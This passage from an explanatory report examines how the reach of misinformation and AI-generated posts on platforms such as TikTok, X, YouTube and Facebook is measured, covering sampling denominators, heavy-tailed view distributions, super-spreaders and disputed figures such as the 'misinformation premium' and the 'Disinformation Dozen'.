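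LinkedIn's 1% is hard to compare with the other figures for the same reason. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its public posts, so the researchers didn't have to rely on search terms. LinkedIn may well have less mis/disinformation than TikTok, but some of the gap could come from how the researchers obtained the posts.

The estimated share also depends on which categories of posts the denominator includes. When Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by all the labelled posts in the first round, including the abusive, borderline and irrelevant ones, TikTok's share fell from 20.1% to 11.2%.

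The estimate for AI-generated content is probably too low. Fact-checkers looked for it by eye, so they could have missed convincing fakes. They also checked only images and video, so the estimate leaves out AI-written text, which could be common on X, Facebook and LinkedIn. TikTok and YouTube may have higher figures partly because they are video platforms.

But the figure can also exaggerate AI's role, because a post counts if any of its images or video are AI-generated, even when the false claim doesn't depend on them. One YouTube video in the sample, with 61,700 views, shows an AI-generated doctor, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", claiming that honey raises testosterone in people. A human presenter could have made the same claim, though perhaps with less apparent medical authority and at a higher cost.

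One set of percentages in the study seems to be missing its denominator. Science Feedback reports that 16.5% of all AI-generated mis/disinformation carried a visible AI label, then gives the proportion as 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook, 0.9% on YouTube and zero elsewhere. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. The platform figures add up to 16.7%, so they are probably each platform's contribution to the total. If so, the fraction of TikTok's AI-generated mis/disinformation that carried a label must be higher than 14%.

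### Platforms' own measures of everything people see

Platforms can sample from all views without using search terms. YouTube does this to estimate its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. It sends a sample of viewed videos to human reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions. The estimate excludes spam and livestreams, and its 95% interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

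In April 2021, YouTube (2021) put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. This was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. By the formula above, estimating the rate with a margin of 0.01 percentage points would take about 650,000 simple random draws. A platform can reduce that number by sampling suspicious videos more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

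Meta applies the same idea in its prevalence figures, but separately for each policy. It estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07-0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10-0.11% two quarters earlier.

These rates can change even when what people view stays the same. Google warns that YouTube's rate will rise if its rules expand to cover new kinds of content, and YouTube attributed a slight increase in 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. Changes in how content is labelled can also affect the rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had changed its reviewers' training and procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar reason for a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta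 has also started using AI tools to measure these rates, which could make its newer figures harder to compare with older ones.

The companies' measures have the better denominator for estimating what people see overall, but their numerator is narrower. For example, a false health video counts towards YouTube's rate only if it breaks YouTube's rules. YouTube's rate and Meta's prevalence figures also don't separate AI-made items from the rest, so they can't replace the estimates in the table.

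### How both "a quarter" and "a tiny fraction" can be right

The best-known estimate with a very broad denominator predates generative AI. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem*, measured what Americans consumed on television, computers and phones. They found that news of any kind made up at most 14.2% of people's daily media consumption. Fake news was about 1% of news consumption and 0.15% of all media consumption.

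The researchers counted the minutes people spent between 2016 and 2018 on sources identified as deceptive, according to CASW's *fake news potent impact may be fake news*, an account of a talk by one of them, Duncan Watts. Americans spent more than 400 minutes a day on media in total, and 0.15% of 400 minutes is 36 seconds. The data left out YouTube and Twitter because picking out news commentary there would have required complicated text analysis.

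A headline that calls a quarter of TikTok posts misleading and a headline that calls fake news a tiny fraction of what people see can both be accurate. The two kinds of share are related by

share of all views = share of views on the topic × the topic's share of all views,

provided that harmful items on other topics don't count. Suppose that the topics in Science Feedback's study make up 10% of what people watch on TikTok. Then the 25% becomes 2.5% of all viewing, and the 6% for AI-generated mis/disinformation becomes 0.6%. The 10% is only an illustration, since the study can't supply the real figure.

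The denominator explains only part of the gap. For it to account for the whole difference between 25% and 0.15%, the topics would have to make up only 0.6% of viewing, which seems too low for health, politics, migration, climate change and a war combined. The two studies also cover different countries, years and media, and they define falsehood differently. Allen and colleagues counted time spent on deceptive sources, so a false claim from an ordinary news outlet would not count. Science Feedback's fact-checkers judged each post separately.

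Falsehoods' share of everything people see is the right figure for judging how much of their attention falsehoods take up. For someone who goes to TikTok to find out whether a vaccine is safe, the share among health posts is more relevant, however much football and comedy the platform carries. Neither figure shows how much harm the posts do. *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem* itself cautions that consumption data can't establish that low exposure is harmless.

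### Which platforms give researchers the data

The platforms have the view logs needed to calculate share of views, but outside researchers usually don't. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study certain risks to society a right to request public data from very large platforms. In December 2024, Science Feedback used that right to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language.

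Only LinkedIn supplied a sample. X refused on 9 January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements. The researchers appealed eight days later and applied again for the second round, but Science Feedback had received no reply by February 2026. It collected X posts with a commercial scraping tool instead.

TikTok and YouTube granted access to their research interfaces, which let researchers search by keyword or date but not draw a random sample. Meta did not provide a random sample either. For Facebook and Instagram, the researchers used the Meta Content Library, a search tool for public posts, but could download posts only from larger or verified accounts. On Facebook, this meant Pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and verified profiles with at least 25,000 followers. A fake that went viral from a small anonymous account would therefore be missing from the downloaded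 posts. Meta reported in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it continued to expand access to the library in late 2025.

A random sample of views would be more useful to researchers than a random sample of posts. On a platform where people publish many millions of posts, even a random sample of 200,000 could miss most of the viral ones, for the same reason that 100 random posts would usually miss the fake recording of the mayor. A platform could instead draw views at random from its logs and give researchers the public posts they belong to. Researchers could then estimate view share by counting labels, without choosing any search terms.

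## Why a few posts take most of the views

In the referendum example, one fake recording got 92% of the views of the AI-made posts. Views on real platforms are usually less concentrated but still heavy-tailed, so an estimate of total reach can depend on whether the analyst's sample includes a few of the most-viewed posts.

### How sharing and recommendation concentrate views

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. A cascade is one user's post of a link, plus all the resulting reposts. The average cascade had only 1.3 posts, so at least 70% had no reposts. About 1 in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and 1 in 100,000 reached 1,000. The cascades that reached 100 posts must have contained roughly 8% or more of all reposts.

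The pattern also appears outside Twitter. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, found similar patterns in seven online settings, including networked games. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, found that it holds for false news too. They studied about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The top 1% of false-news cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people each, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000.

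Popular posts mostly got their audience from one big broadcast. Goel and colleagues measured the average number of repost steps between any two posts in a cascade, meaning an original post and all its reposts. This distance is about 2 if everyone reposts from the same source, and higher if the post passes along a chain of people. Even for images and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was below 3.

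The researchers then simulated cascades among 25 million users. When users had similar numbers of contacts and every item was equally contagious, the cascades were all of similar size. Making a few items far more contagious produced a few very large cascades, but these were long chains, unlike those on Twitter. Giving a few users far more followers matched Twitter better, even with every item equally contagious. *T-RECS* (2021), which repeated the simulation, reports that about one item in a thousand became popular in this version. So a post can get an enormous audience without being unusually appealing if someone with many followers happens to share it.

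Recommendation systems can concentrate views further, because they tend to show people more of what has already done well. Suppose a platform shows two new videos to 100 people each. Viewers like the first slightly more, so in each later round the platform triples the first video's audience and doubles the second's. After ten of these rounds, the first has an audience of 5.9 million and the second has about 100,000. Real systems are more complicated, but any system that multiplies audiences this way turns small differences in appeal into large differences in audience.

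### How much the top 1% gets

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, a type of power law. Every item has at least m views, and the fraction of items with more than x views is

(m / x)^α.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. In the Twitter data, cascades of 1,000 posts or more were about 25 times rarer than cascades of 100 or more. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, α was roughly 1.4.

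Let t be the number of views an item needs to be in the top fraction p. Setting (m / t)^α equal to p gives t = m × p^(−1/α). The mean number of views per item is m × α / (α − 1), provided that α is above 1. The items above t also follow a Pareto distribution, with t as their minimum, so their mean is t × α / (α − 1). Their share of views is their share of items multiplied by the ratio of the two means:

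p × (t / m) = p^(1 − 1/α).

| α | Top 10% of items | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 81% of views | 66% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The examples below use α = 1.2 as an illustration, not as an estimate for AI misuse. Small changes in α change the results a great deal, and some real distributions are more extreme. *Cascading Behavior in Large Blog Graphs* (2007) fitted cascades of links between blogs with a power law that corresponds to an α of about 1, at which the theoretical mean is infinite and the formula no longer works.

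### Why a random sample usually underestimates total reach

Suppose a database holds 10,000 incidents, and the ten most viewed account for 32% of all views, the share the formula gives for α = 1.2. An analyst estimates the total views by looking up the views of 100 incidents chosen at random and multiplying their sum by 100.

Each of the ten largest incidents has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.99^10, or 90%. Estimates from samples that miss all ten average 68% of the true total. The other samples count each of the ten they include as 100 incidents of that size, so their estimates average about four times the true total. The errors cancel over many samples, but an analyst usually has only one, and it will probably give a figure that is much too low.

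A larger sample helps little. For most kinds of data, quadrupling the sample halves the typical error, but with α = 1.2 the error shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as many incidents. The usual margin of error for a mean is also misleading, because it relies on the variance, which is infinite in a Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less. A sample that misses the incidents with the largest reach will look more precise than it is.

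View-weighted sampling avoids the problem only if the analyst already has view counts for every item. Researchers may have to look up the audience for each incident separately.

### Why averages and trends are unstable

Counting every item removes the sampling error, but the total can still jump from year to year by chance. Suppose people post 10,000 fakes every year, each gets at least 1,000 views, and α stays at 1.2. In a typical year, the most-viewed fake gets about 3 million views and all the fakes together get about 50 million. In one year out of ten, the top fake gets more than 14 million, which adds about a fifth to the total. In one year out of a hundred, it gets at least about 100 million, and the total roughly triples. A newspaper would probably look for a cause, such as a new video generator, even though nothing about the fakes or their audience had changed.

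Medians are much steadier, but they don't show how large the largest items are. The fake recording in the referendum example would have barely moved the median for AI-made posts.

Early data on AI-made images and videos on X show how medians can mislead. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) identified 556 posts between December 2022 and September 2023, which together had over 1.5 billion views. Political posts had a higher median number of views than non-political ones, and videos had a higher median than images. But the three most-viewed images were all non-political: a picture of Elon Musk (77 million views), an imaginary Netflix-themed restaurant (69 million) and cats arranged to spell out a hidden message (61.7 million). These three were about 0.5% of the posts and had up to 14% of the views.

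Corsi and colleagues also report that non-political posts and images were more likely to go viral, which they defined as getting at least ten times the median number of views per follower. The evidence is thin, because non-political posts made up 64% of viral posts and 59% of all posts, while images made up 77% of viral posts and 76% of all posts.

### How to report heavy-tailed data

A useful summary gives the share of views that went to the largest items and several quantiles. For the 10,000 fakes above, it could show that half got fewer than about 1,800 views, 10% got more than 6,800, and 1% got more than 46,000. The theoretical mean of 6,000 describes a typical fake poorly, because only about 12% of the fakes would exceed it. Giving the total with and without the largest item also shows how much depends on a single post.

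The number of items above a fixed view threshold is a steadier measure of trends than total views. About 40 of the 10,000 fakes would pass 100,000 views in an average year, and that number would typically vary by about 6 by chance. A rise from 40 to 80 would be good evidence of a real change, whereas a doubling of total views might come from one post. However, the threshold count doesn't distinguish a fake with 100,000 views from one with 100 million.

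An analyst can estimate total reach by measuring all of the largest incidents and a random sample of the rest. Measuring the 100 largest of the 10,000 incidents and a random 100 of the others would usually give an estimate within about 15% of the true total, which is far more accurate than an estimate from 200 random incidents.

It is hard to know which incidents are the largest before measuring them. News coverage and the follower counts of the accounts involved can help, but neither is reliable. If a very large incident ends up in the group that the analyst only samples, the estimate of total reach will again depend heavily on whether the sample happens to include it.

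### Power law or lognormal?

Real view counts may fit a lognormal distribution as well as they fit a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Repeated multiplication tends to produce this pattern. If a post's audience grows by a random factor every hour, the logarithm of its views is a sum of many random amounts, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. If posts also stop growing at widely varying times, a similar process can produce a power law instead.

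Lognormal and Pareto distributions are hard to tell apart because they differ mainly among the very largest items, and there are few of those. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, the top 1% of posts get 46% of the views, the top 0.1% get 32%, and the top 0.01% get 22%. In a lognormal distribution where the top 1% also get 46%, the top 0.1% get 20% and the top 0.01% get 7%. A sample of 10,000 posts has only one post in that last group.

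The choice between a power law and a lognormal distribution matters most for predicting how many views the next hugely popular post could get. A power law predicts much higher numbers, though both models must fail at some point because a post can't reach more people than the platform has users. The choice matters less for everyday sampling. The lognormal has a finite variance, but in this example the standard error of a mean from 100 random posts would still be larger than the mean.

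### Whether AI-made misinformation is more likely to go viral

The mathematics applies to both human-made and AI-made content. Whether AI-made posts do better than others is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from X's Community Notes, a system in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people with differing viewpoints rate it as helpful.

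*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 misleading posts with helpful notes. A language model read the notes and classified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, as AI-generated. These averaged 2.8 million views, compared with 2.0 million for the others. They therefore received about 10% of the views, 1.36 times their share of posts.

The AI-made posts came from smaller accounts, with an average of about 596,000 followers compared with 882,000. After adjusting for followers, topic, type of media and other differences, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-made posts got 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. The increase in views fell to about 10% when they used only the posts that the model classified with high confidence, and rose to about 20% when they adjusted for whether note-writers had marked the media as manipulated.

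A 12% difference is small compared with the variation in views among AI-made posts, where the standard deviation is 3.6 times the mean. The unadjusted gap in views is also unstable, as one would expect with this much variation. It was 8% in an earlier version of the paper, which used a somewhat different set of posts and another model to classify them, and is 40% in the current one. The adjusted gap rose only from 10% to 12%.

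More views did not mean greater believability or harm. In another set of ratings, a language model put 77% of the AI-made posts in the lowest category for believability, compared with 62% of the others, and 38% in the lowest category for harmfulness, compared with 28%. Many of the AI-made posts were entertainment, so weighting them by views alone would exaggerate their importance relative to other misinformation. The believability ratings are less certain, because they matched human judgements 83% of the time, compared with 98% for the harmfulness ratings.

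Selection is a bigger problem, because a post enters the data only if someone notices it, writes a note and gets enough raters to agree. Posts that hardly anyone saw are therefore mostly missing. Under the Pareto distribution used above, the mean number of views above a threshold doesn't depend on how many items fall below it. If people posted a million more AI-made fakes that nobody saw, the average for AI-made posts with notes would stay the same, while the average for all AI-made posts would fall sharply. The 12% advantage therefore applies to misleading posts that attracted attention, and can't be extended to everything people make with AI.

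The selection may also work differently for AI-made posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, including notes that never reached agreement. Raters reached agreement on 36% of posts with AI-made videos, compared with about 30% for edited or miscaptioned ones. If an AI-made video needs less attention to get a helpful note, the Drolsbach and Pröllochs data will include more AI-made posts with small audiences, which would make the advantage of AI-made posts in views look too small. But AI-made videos also waited longer for a first note, a median of 11.3 hours compared with 9.1 for miscaptioned ones. The delay gives them more time to spread uncorrected, which could raise their views for reasons unrelated to their appeal.

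Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and classed the top 1% each month as viral. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts with notes, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts as among all video posts with notes. Miscaptioned material, which is real but presented misleadingly, was slightly less common among viral posts, for both images and videos.

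The advantage was fairly persistent, but each month's figure is based on very few posts. With roughly 2,000 image entries a month, only about 20 would count as viral, so a single extra AI-made post could move the ratio by about 0.3. The measure also favours posts that people like without sharing or discussing, because likes far outnumber reposts on X. AI-made posts get a relatively large share of their engagement from likes, so their advantage in views may be smaller.

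### Larger cascades on Reddit

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025), a study of Reddit, appears to find a much stronger effect, but its method makes the result hard to trust. The study grouped 5,660 posts from five forums into 1,804 cascades, mostly by matching image URLs and following links between reposts, and used software to flag misinformation and AI-made images. Cascades with both flags averaged 27 posts, compared with 5.1 for AI-made images alone, 2.6 for misinformation alone and 2.3 for neither.

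The average of 27 must come from a small number of cascades. Given the sizes of the other groups, if more than about 60 of the 1,804 cascades had both flags, the total would exceed 5,660 posts. A few very large cascades could account for most of the difference. A cascade's size may also be the reason it has both flags, rather than the result. If one flagged post is enough to flag a cascade, a cascade with 100 posts has many more chances to get both flags than a cascade with two.

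The finding that these cascades were also deeper adds no information beyond their size. Where Reddit did not record the source of a repost, Chauhan and colleagues linked the repost to the previous post in time, which turns independent reposts into a chain. In all four groups, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain.

Posts flagged only as misinformation had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of about 35,600, compared with 23,000 for posts also flagged as containing AI-made images and 1,800 for posts flagged only for AI-made images. By this measure, misinformation with an AI-made image drew a smaller audience response than misinformation without one.

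### Seven tweets from one prompt

One case shows the difference between producing AI-made content and distributing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation the company named "Fish Food", in which ChatGPT accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar generated social media posts. Once, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

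The most-viewed of the six AI-made tweets got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because all six were made with AI, the use of AI can't explain why one got more than 2,600 times as many views as another. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

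Followers don't explain the whole gap either. The large account got about one view for every 4 followers, while the small one got about one for every 15. The difference could come from the wording of the tweets, X's recommendations or luck, and two accounts are too few to tell. Some posts reach people far beyond their author's followers. In the data from Corsi and colleagues, an AI-made image of the video game character Princess Peach playing golf got 9.1 million views, and its views per follower were 5,687 times the median.

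An operation can produce many posts and still reach few people. In another operation that OpenAI disrupted, aimed at Argentina, the instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day, but a typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. Counting generated posts would make this operation look large, even though the posts had almost no visible audience.

If an AI company had blocked the Fish Food prompt, it would have stopped seven tweets. But the account with 600,000 followers could still have posted a tweet written by a person, which would probably have reached a similar number of people. AI may matter more over a longer period if a steady supply of easily produced posts helps an account gain followers. Comparing tweets from a single batch can't detect that effect because each account already had its followers when it posted.

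## Super-spreaders: how concentrated sharing and exposure are

A few accounts may do most of the posting, a few may get most of the views, and a few users may do most of the viewing. Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose one campaigner wrote 90 of the 100 little-seen AI-made posts about the referendum, and someone else uploaded the fake recording of the mayor. The campaigner then accounts for 89% of the AI-made posts but 7% of their views, while the uploader accounts for 1% of the posts and 92% of the views. Viewing could be concentrated regardless of who wrote the posts, for example if 2,000 people who refresh their feeds all day accounted for 200,000 of the 250,000 views.

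The campaigner is a super-spreader in the usual sense, one of the very small group of accounts that do most of the sharing of a given kind of content. Studies of super-spreaders mostly measure posting, because posts are public and views usually aren't.

### Fake-news sharing on Twitter in 2020

The best-documented case comes from before AI-made content was common. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) matched American voter records to Twitter accounts by name and location to build a panel of 664,391 registered voters who were active around the 2020 election. It defined fake-news sites as sites that look like news outlets but lack editorial standards. Between August and November, 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of the panel's tweets that linked to political stories on these sites.

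The researchers chose the 80% cut-off in advance, so the finding is how few people it took to reach it. For political news from other sites, it took 11,199 people, or 1.7% of the panel. *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) also reports that the sharing of fake news was more concentrated than that of 99% of the hundreds of other Twitter topics it was compared with.

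The label "fake news" here applies to the site, and many of the stories may have been accurate. When the researchers checked 50 of the tweets by hand, they could trace the main claim of 17 to a falsehood that fact-checkers had already documented.

The super-spreaders were mostly real and very persistent people. Their average age was 58, and 59% were women. They posted nearly 16 political links a day, about three of which led to fake-news sites, and three-quarters of their tweets were retweets. To look for bots, the researchers read the tweets of 100 accounts that the detection tool Botometer had rated as probably automated. Only 7.1% of these accounts seemed automated. The researchers treat this as an upper limit for the whole group because they checked only the most suspicious accounts, although the margin of error reaches 12.2%.

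### Why 80% of shares is not 80% of exposure

Twitter did not release data on who saw which tweets, so Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated exposure from tweets by the accounts each panel member followed. This estimate includes tweets that panel members may not have seen and leaves out any that Twitter recommended from accounts they didn't follow.

Only 5.2% of the panel followed any of the 2,107 super-spreaders. For the average follower, the super-spreaders supplied 24.4% of the available fake news, and for 11.3% of followers they were the only source.

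These figures allow a rough estimate of the super-spreaders' share of all the fake news available to the panel. Fake news made up 4.11% of the political news available to the average follower, compared with 1.66% for the average panel member. If everyone had the same amount of political news available, the share would be

5.2% × (4.11 ÷ 1.66) × 24.4% ≈ 3%.

Followers of super-spreaders probably follow more political accounts than other people do. If they had five times as much political news available, the share would be about 10%.

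The share drops from 80% to between 3% and 10% partly because the denominator changes. The 80% is a share of what panel members posted, while the lower figures are shares of what everyone they followed posted, including politicians, commentators and ordinary users outside the panel. The full set of matched accounts covered only about 3% of adult American Twitter users, so most of the country's super-spreaders must have been outside it. Their tweets are in the denominator of the lower figures but not the numerator. All of Twitter's super-spreaders together would have had a larger share of exposure, though the study can't show how much larger.

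Even in data covering every user, super-spreaders' share of fake-news tweets would match their share of views only if their tweets got average audiences. The median super-spreader had 1,148 followers, which is seven times the panel's median but tiny compared with a celebrity's following. Suppose super-spreaders post 800 of 1,000 fake-news tweets and get 100 views for each. Other people post the remaining 200 and average 2,000 views, because a few of them are famous. Super-spreaders would then account for 80% of the tweets and 17% of the views.

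The researchers identified 1,639 super-spreaders from August's tweets alone and calculated that suspending them would have removed 66.8% of the panel's fake-news shares over the next three months. But people's exposure to fake news could have fallen by much less, and some of the suspended users would probably have opened new accounts.

### AI-generated posts on X in 2024

In a similar study of AI-made content, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images about the US election, posted between July and September 2024. The software classified about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated. These are percentages of items, since the study did not measure views, and they include harmless material as well as misuse.

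The study reports that about 3% of text sharers posted 80% of the AI-generated texts, and about 10% of image sharers posted 80% of the AI-generated images. These percentages must refer to everyone who posted a text or an image about the election, not just those who shared AI-generated content. The software flagged about 339,000 texts, and 170,980 users posted at least one of them. If 3% of those users had posted 80% of the texts, the other 166,000 users would have posted only 68,000 texts between them, which is less than one each.

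On that reading, about 93,000 users posted 80% of the AI-generated texts, and they were more than half of the users who posted any. For images, about 38,000 users posted 80%, or 43% of those who posted any. Users who shared AI-generated texts averaged only two each over three months. The concentration that Chen and colleagues found mostly reflects the large number of people who posted no AI-generated content.

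The fraction of users who produced 80% of the AI-generated texts in 2024 was about ten times the fraction who produced 80% of the fake-news links in 2020. Chen and colleagues also conclude that AI sharing is less concentrated. But the 2020 panel included people who had only liked tweets, while the 2024 data include only people who posted about the election. Including people who never post makes the same sharing look more concentrated.

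Detection errors may also make AI sharing look more widespread than it was. The text detector misclassified roughly 4% of the tweets in its test, and it flagged only 1.4% of those in the real data. If many of the flagged tweets were written by humans, they would be scattered across thousands of users with one or two each, which is roughly the pattern the study found.

Chen and colleagues also identified 303 super-spreaders using a stricter definition that requires an audience. An account scores h if at least h of its AI-made tweets each got at least h retweets, and the top 1% of eligible accounts counted as super-spreaders. About 83% of the image super-spreaders paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. The subscription may have helped them find an audience, but people who already have an audience also have more reason to subscribe.

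These super-spreaders had higher bot scores than other accounts that shared AI-made content. This is weak evidence of automation, because the scores came from Botometer, and when Baribi-Bartov and colleagues had checked high-scoring accounts by hand, most looked human.

### The "misinformation premium"

Neither study shows whether misleading accounts get more attention than reliable ones of the same size. Science Feedback tried to measure this in its October 2025 study of six platforms. It compared accounts that had shared at least two false or misleading posts with credible sources, such as professional news outlets. For each group, it calculated the average likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers. It calls the ratio between the two groups' averages the "misinformation premium".

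The premium was about 11 on YouTube, 10 on X, 9 on Facebook, 4 on Instagram and 2 on TikTok. On LinkedIn, the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives the averages behind these ratios. It also gives averages for accounts that fit neither group, many of which mainly post opinion.

| Platform | Misleading accounts | Credible sources | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
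| X | 11.9 | 1.3 | 18.1 |
| Facebook | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Instagram | 13.3 | 4.3 | 16.8 |
| TikTok | 27.0 | 12.7 | 38.2 |
| LinkedIn | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

(Dividing the averages gives about 8 for Facebook and 3 for Instagram, so Science Feedback must have calculated its ratios in a slightly different way.)

The premium of 10 for misleading posts on X compares engagement per follower, not total engagement per post. The credible sources there averaged about 1,029,000 followers, compared with 115,000 for the misleading accounts. Multiplying followers by engagement per follower gives roughly 1,300 interactions per post for credible sources and 1,400 for misleading accounts. On TikTok, the same calculation gives about 11,300 for credible sources and 3,200 for misleading accounts. Multiplying averages is crude, but it shows how much of the premium depends on dividing by followers.

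Science Feedback describes the premium as an indicator of algorithmic amplification. The platforms' algorithms may well contribute, but the data can't separate their effect from other causes. Misleading accounts may have more devoted followers or provoke more arguments in the comments. News outlets publish many routine stories that few people react to, and older accounts may have many followers who no longer use the platform. Science Feedback repeated the comparison among accounts with similar follower counts and got generally similar results, so account size alone doesn't explain the premium.

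On X, Instagram and TikTok, the accounts in the "neither" column got more engagement per follower than the misleading accounts did. The premium on those platforms may have more to do with how little people interact with news outlets than with falsehood. That explanation works less well for YouTube and Facebook, where misleading accounts were far ahead of both other groups.

The premium on X rose from about 4 in spring 2025 to about 10 in October. But among the accounts that Science Feedback tracked in both periods, the change in engagement per follower did not differ significantly between misleading and credible accounts. So some of the rise could come from changes in which accounts were on the list. To measure the algorithm's role, researchers would need to know how many views came from recommendations, or run an experiment that switches recommendations off for some users.

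### The "Disinformation Dozen"

In March 2021, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, said that twelve people and organisations were behind up to 65% of anti-vaccine content on major social networks (press release, *Disinformation Dozen*, PR Newswire, 2021). For Facebook alone, CCDH's figure was 73%. That August, Facebook replied that the twelve were responsible for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content (Bickert, *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, 2021).

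CCDH based its Facebook figure on 483 pieces of content that members of 30 anti-vaccine groups had linked to over six weeks. It checked whether each piece featured any of the twelve or came from a website connected with them, then looked up how often people had posted or shared it anywhere on Facebook. People had posted or shared the 483 pieces 689,404 times in total, and content from the twelve accounted for 503,896 of those, or 73%.

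The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a share of posts and reposts rather than views, and it covers only links circulating in those groups. On Twitter, CCDH instead searched for anti-vaccine tweets by keyword and found that the twelve featured in only 17%. The 65% combines the two samples, with Facebook making up 85% of the total.

Facebook's 0.05% has a much broader denominator, because vaccine-related content includes news reports and advice from health authorities. Its numerator covers the twelve's own posts about vaccines, true or false, and web addresses associated with the twelve. Writing for CCDH, Ahmed (2021) objected in *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign* that this misses ordinary users' posts of images and videos featuring the twelve, and copies of their articles on other sites. Facebook did not give the dates its figure covers or explain how it identified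 vaccine-related content, so outsiders can't check it.

If all of the twelve's vaccine posts count as anti-vaccine, the figures are related by

the twelve's share of anti-vaccine views = their share of all vaccine views ÷ anti-vaccine content's share of all vaccine views.

If anti-vaccine content made up 1% of all vaccine views, the twelve would have had 5% of anti-vaccine views. If it made up 10%, they would have had 0.5%. They could have had 73% only if anti-vaccine content made up less than 0.07% of vaccine views, or about one view in 1,500. That seems too low, so the different denominators probably don't explain the whole gap. Facebook may have missed many reposts, or CCDH may have chosen groups where the twelve were unusually popular. The twelve's links may also have got fewer views per share than other anti-vaccine content.

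Ahmed complained that Facebook had never published the total number of views anti-vaccine content received. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's follow-up report, *The Disinformation Dozen*, refers to disinformation viewed up to 29 million times, but that figure is hard to interpret without the total.

Facebook's internal research supports the broader idea that a few people do most of the posting. Dwoskin (2021) reported in *Massive Facebook study on users' doubt in vaccines finds a small group* that the company had divided its American users, groups and pages into 638 segments. Ten of the segments contained half of all vaccine-hesitant content, and 111 users had posted half of the vaccine-hesitant content in the segment that had the most. But the research covered all expressions of doubt, including sincere worries about side effects.

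Facebook also credited content to whoever posted it, whereas CCDH credited the original source. If 12,000 people share one article by Joseph Mercola, one of the twelve, CCDH's method attributes all 12,000 shares to Mercola, while Facebook's attributes them to 12,000 different users. Whether a few people are responsible for most misinformation therefore depends on whether "responsible" means making it or passing it on.

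### A small audience sees most of it

Exposure is concentrated too. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a small fringe seeks it out and sees a lot. In one study it cites, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US election. In another, 1% accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

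Averages describe an audience badly when a few people have most of the exposures. If 1% of users have 80% of the exposures and the overall average is five per person, users in that 1% average 400 each and the rest average about one.

View share doesn't measure how concentrated exposure is. Science Feedback's 25% for TikTok could mean that a quarter of the posts each viewer saw were misleading, or that a quarter of viewers saw only misleading posts and the rest saw none.

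Public shares also don't show what people read. In a study that Budak and colleagues cite, fake-news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had shared publicly at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Relying on the widely shared links would therefore have overstated these sites' share of clicks nearly threefold.

Super-spreaders reach only part of this fringe directly. In the 2020 Twitter panel, among the tenth of users whose feeds had the highest proportion of fake news, only 22% followed one of the 2,107 super-spreaders. Many of the others probably followed super-spreaders outside the panel or got fake news from people who shared it less often.

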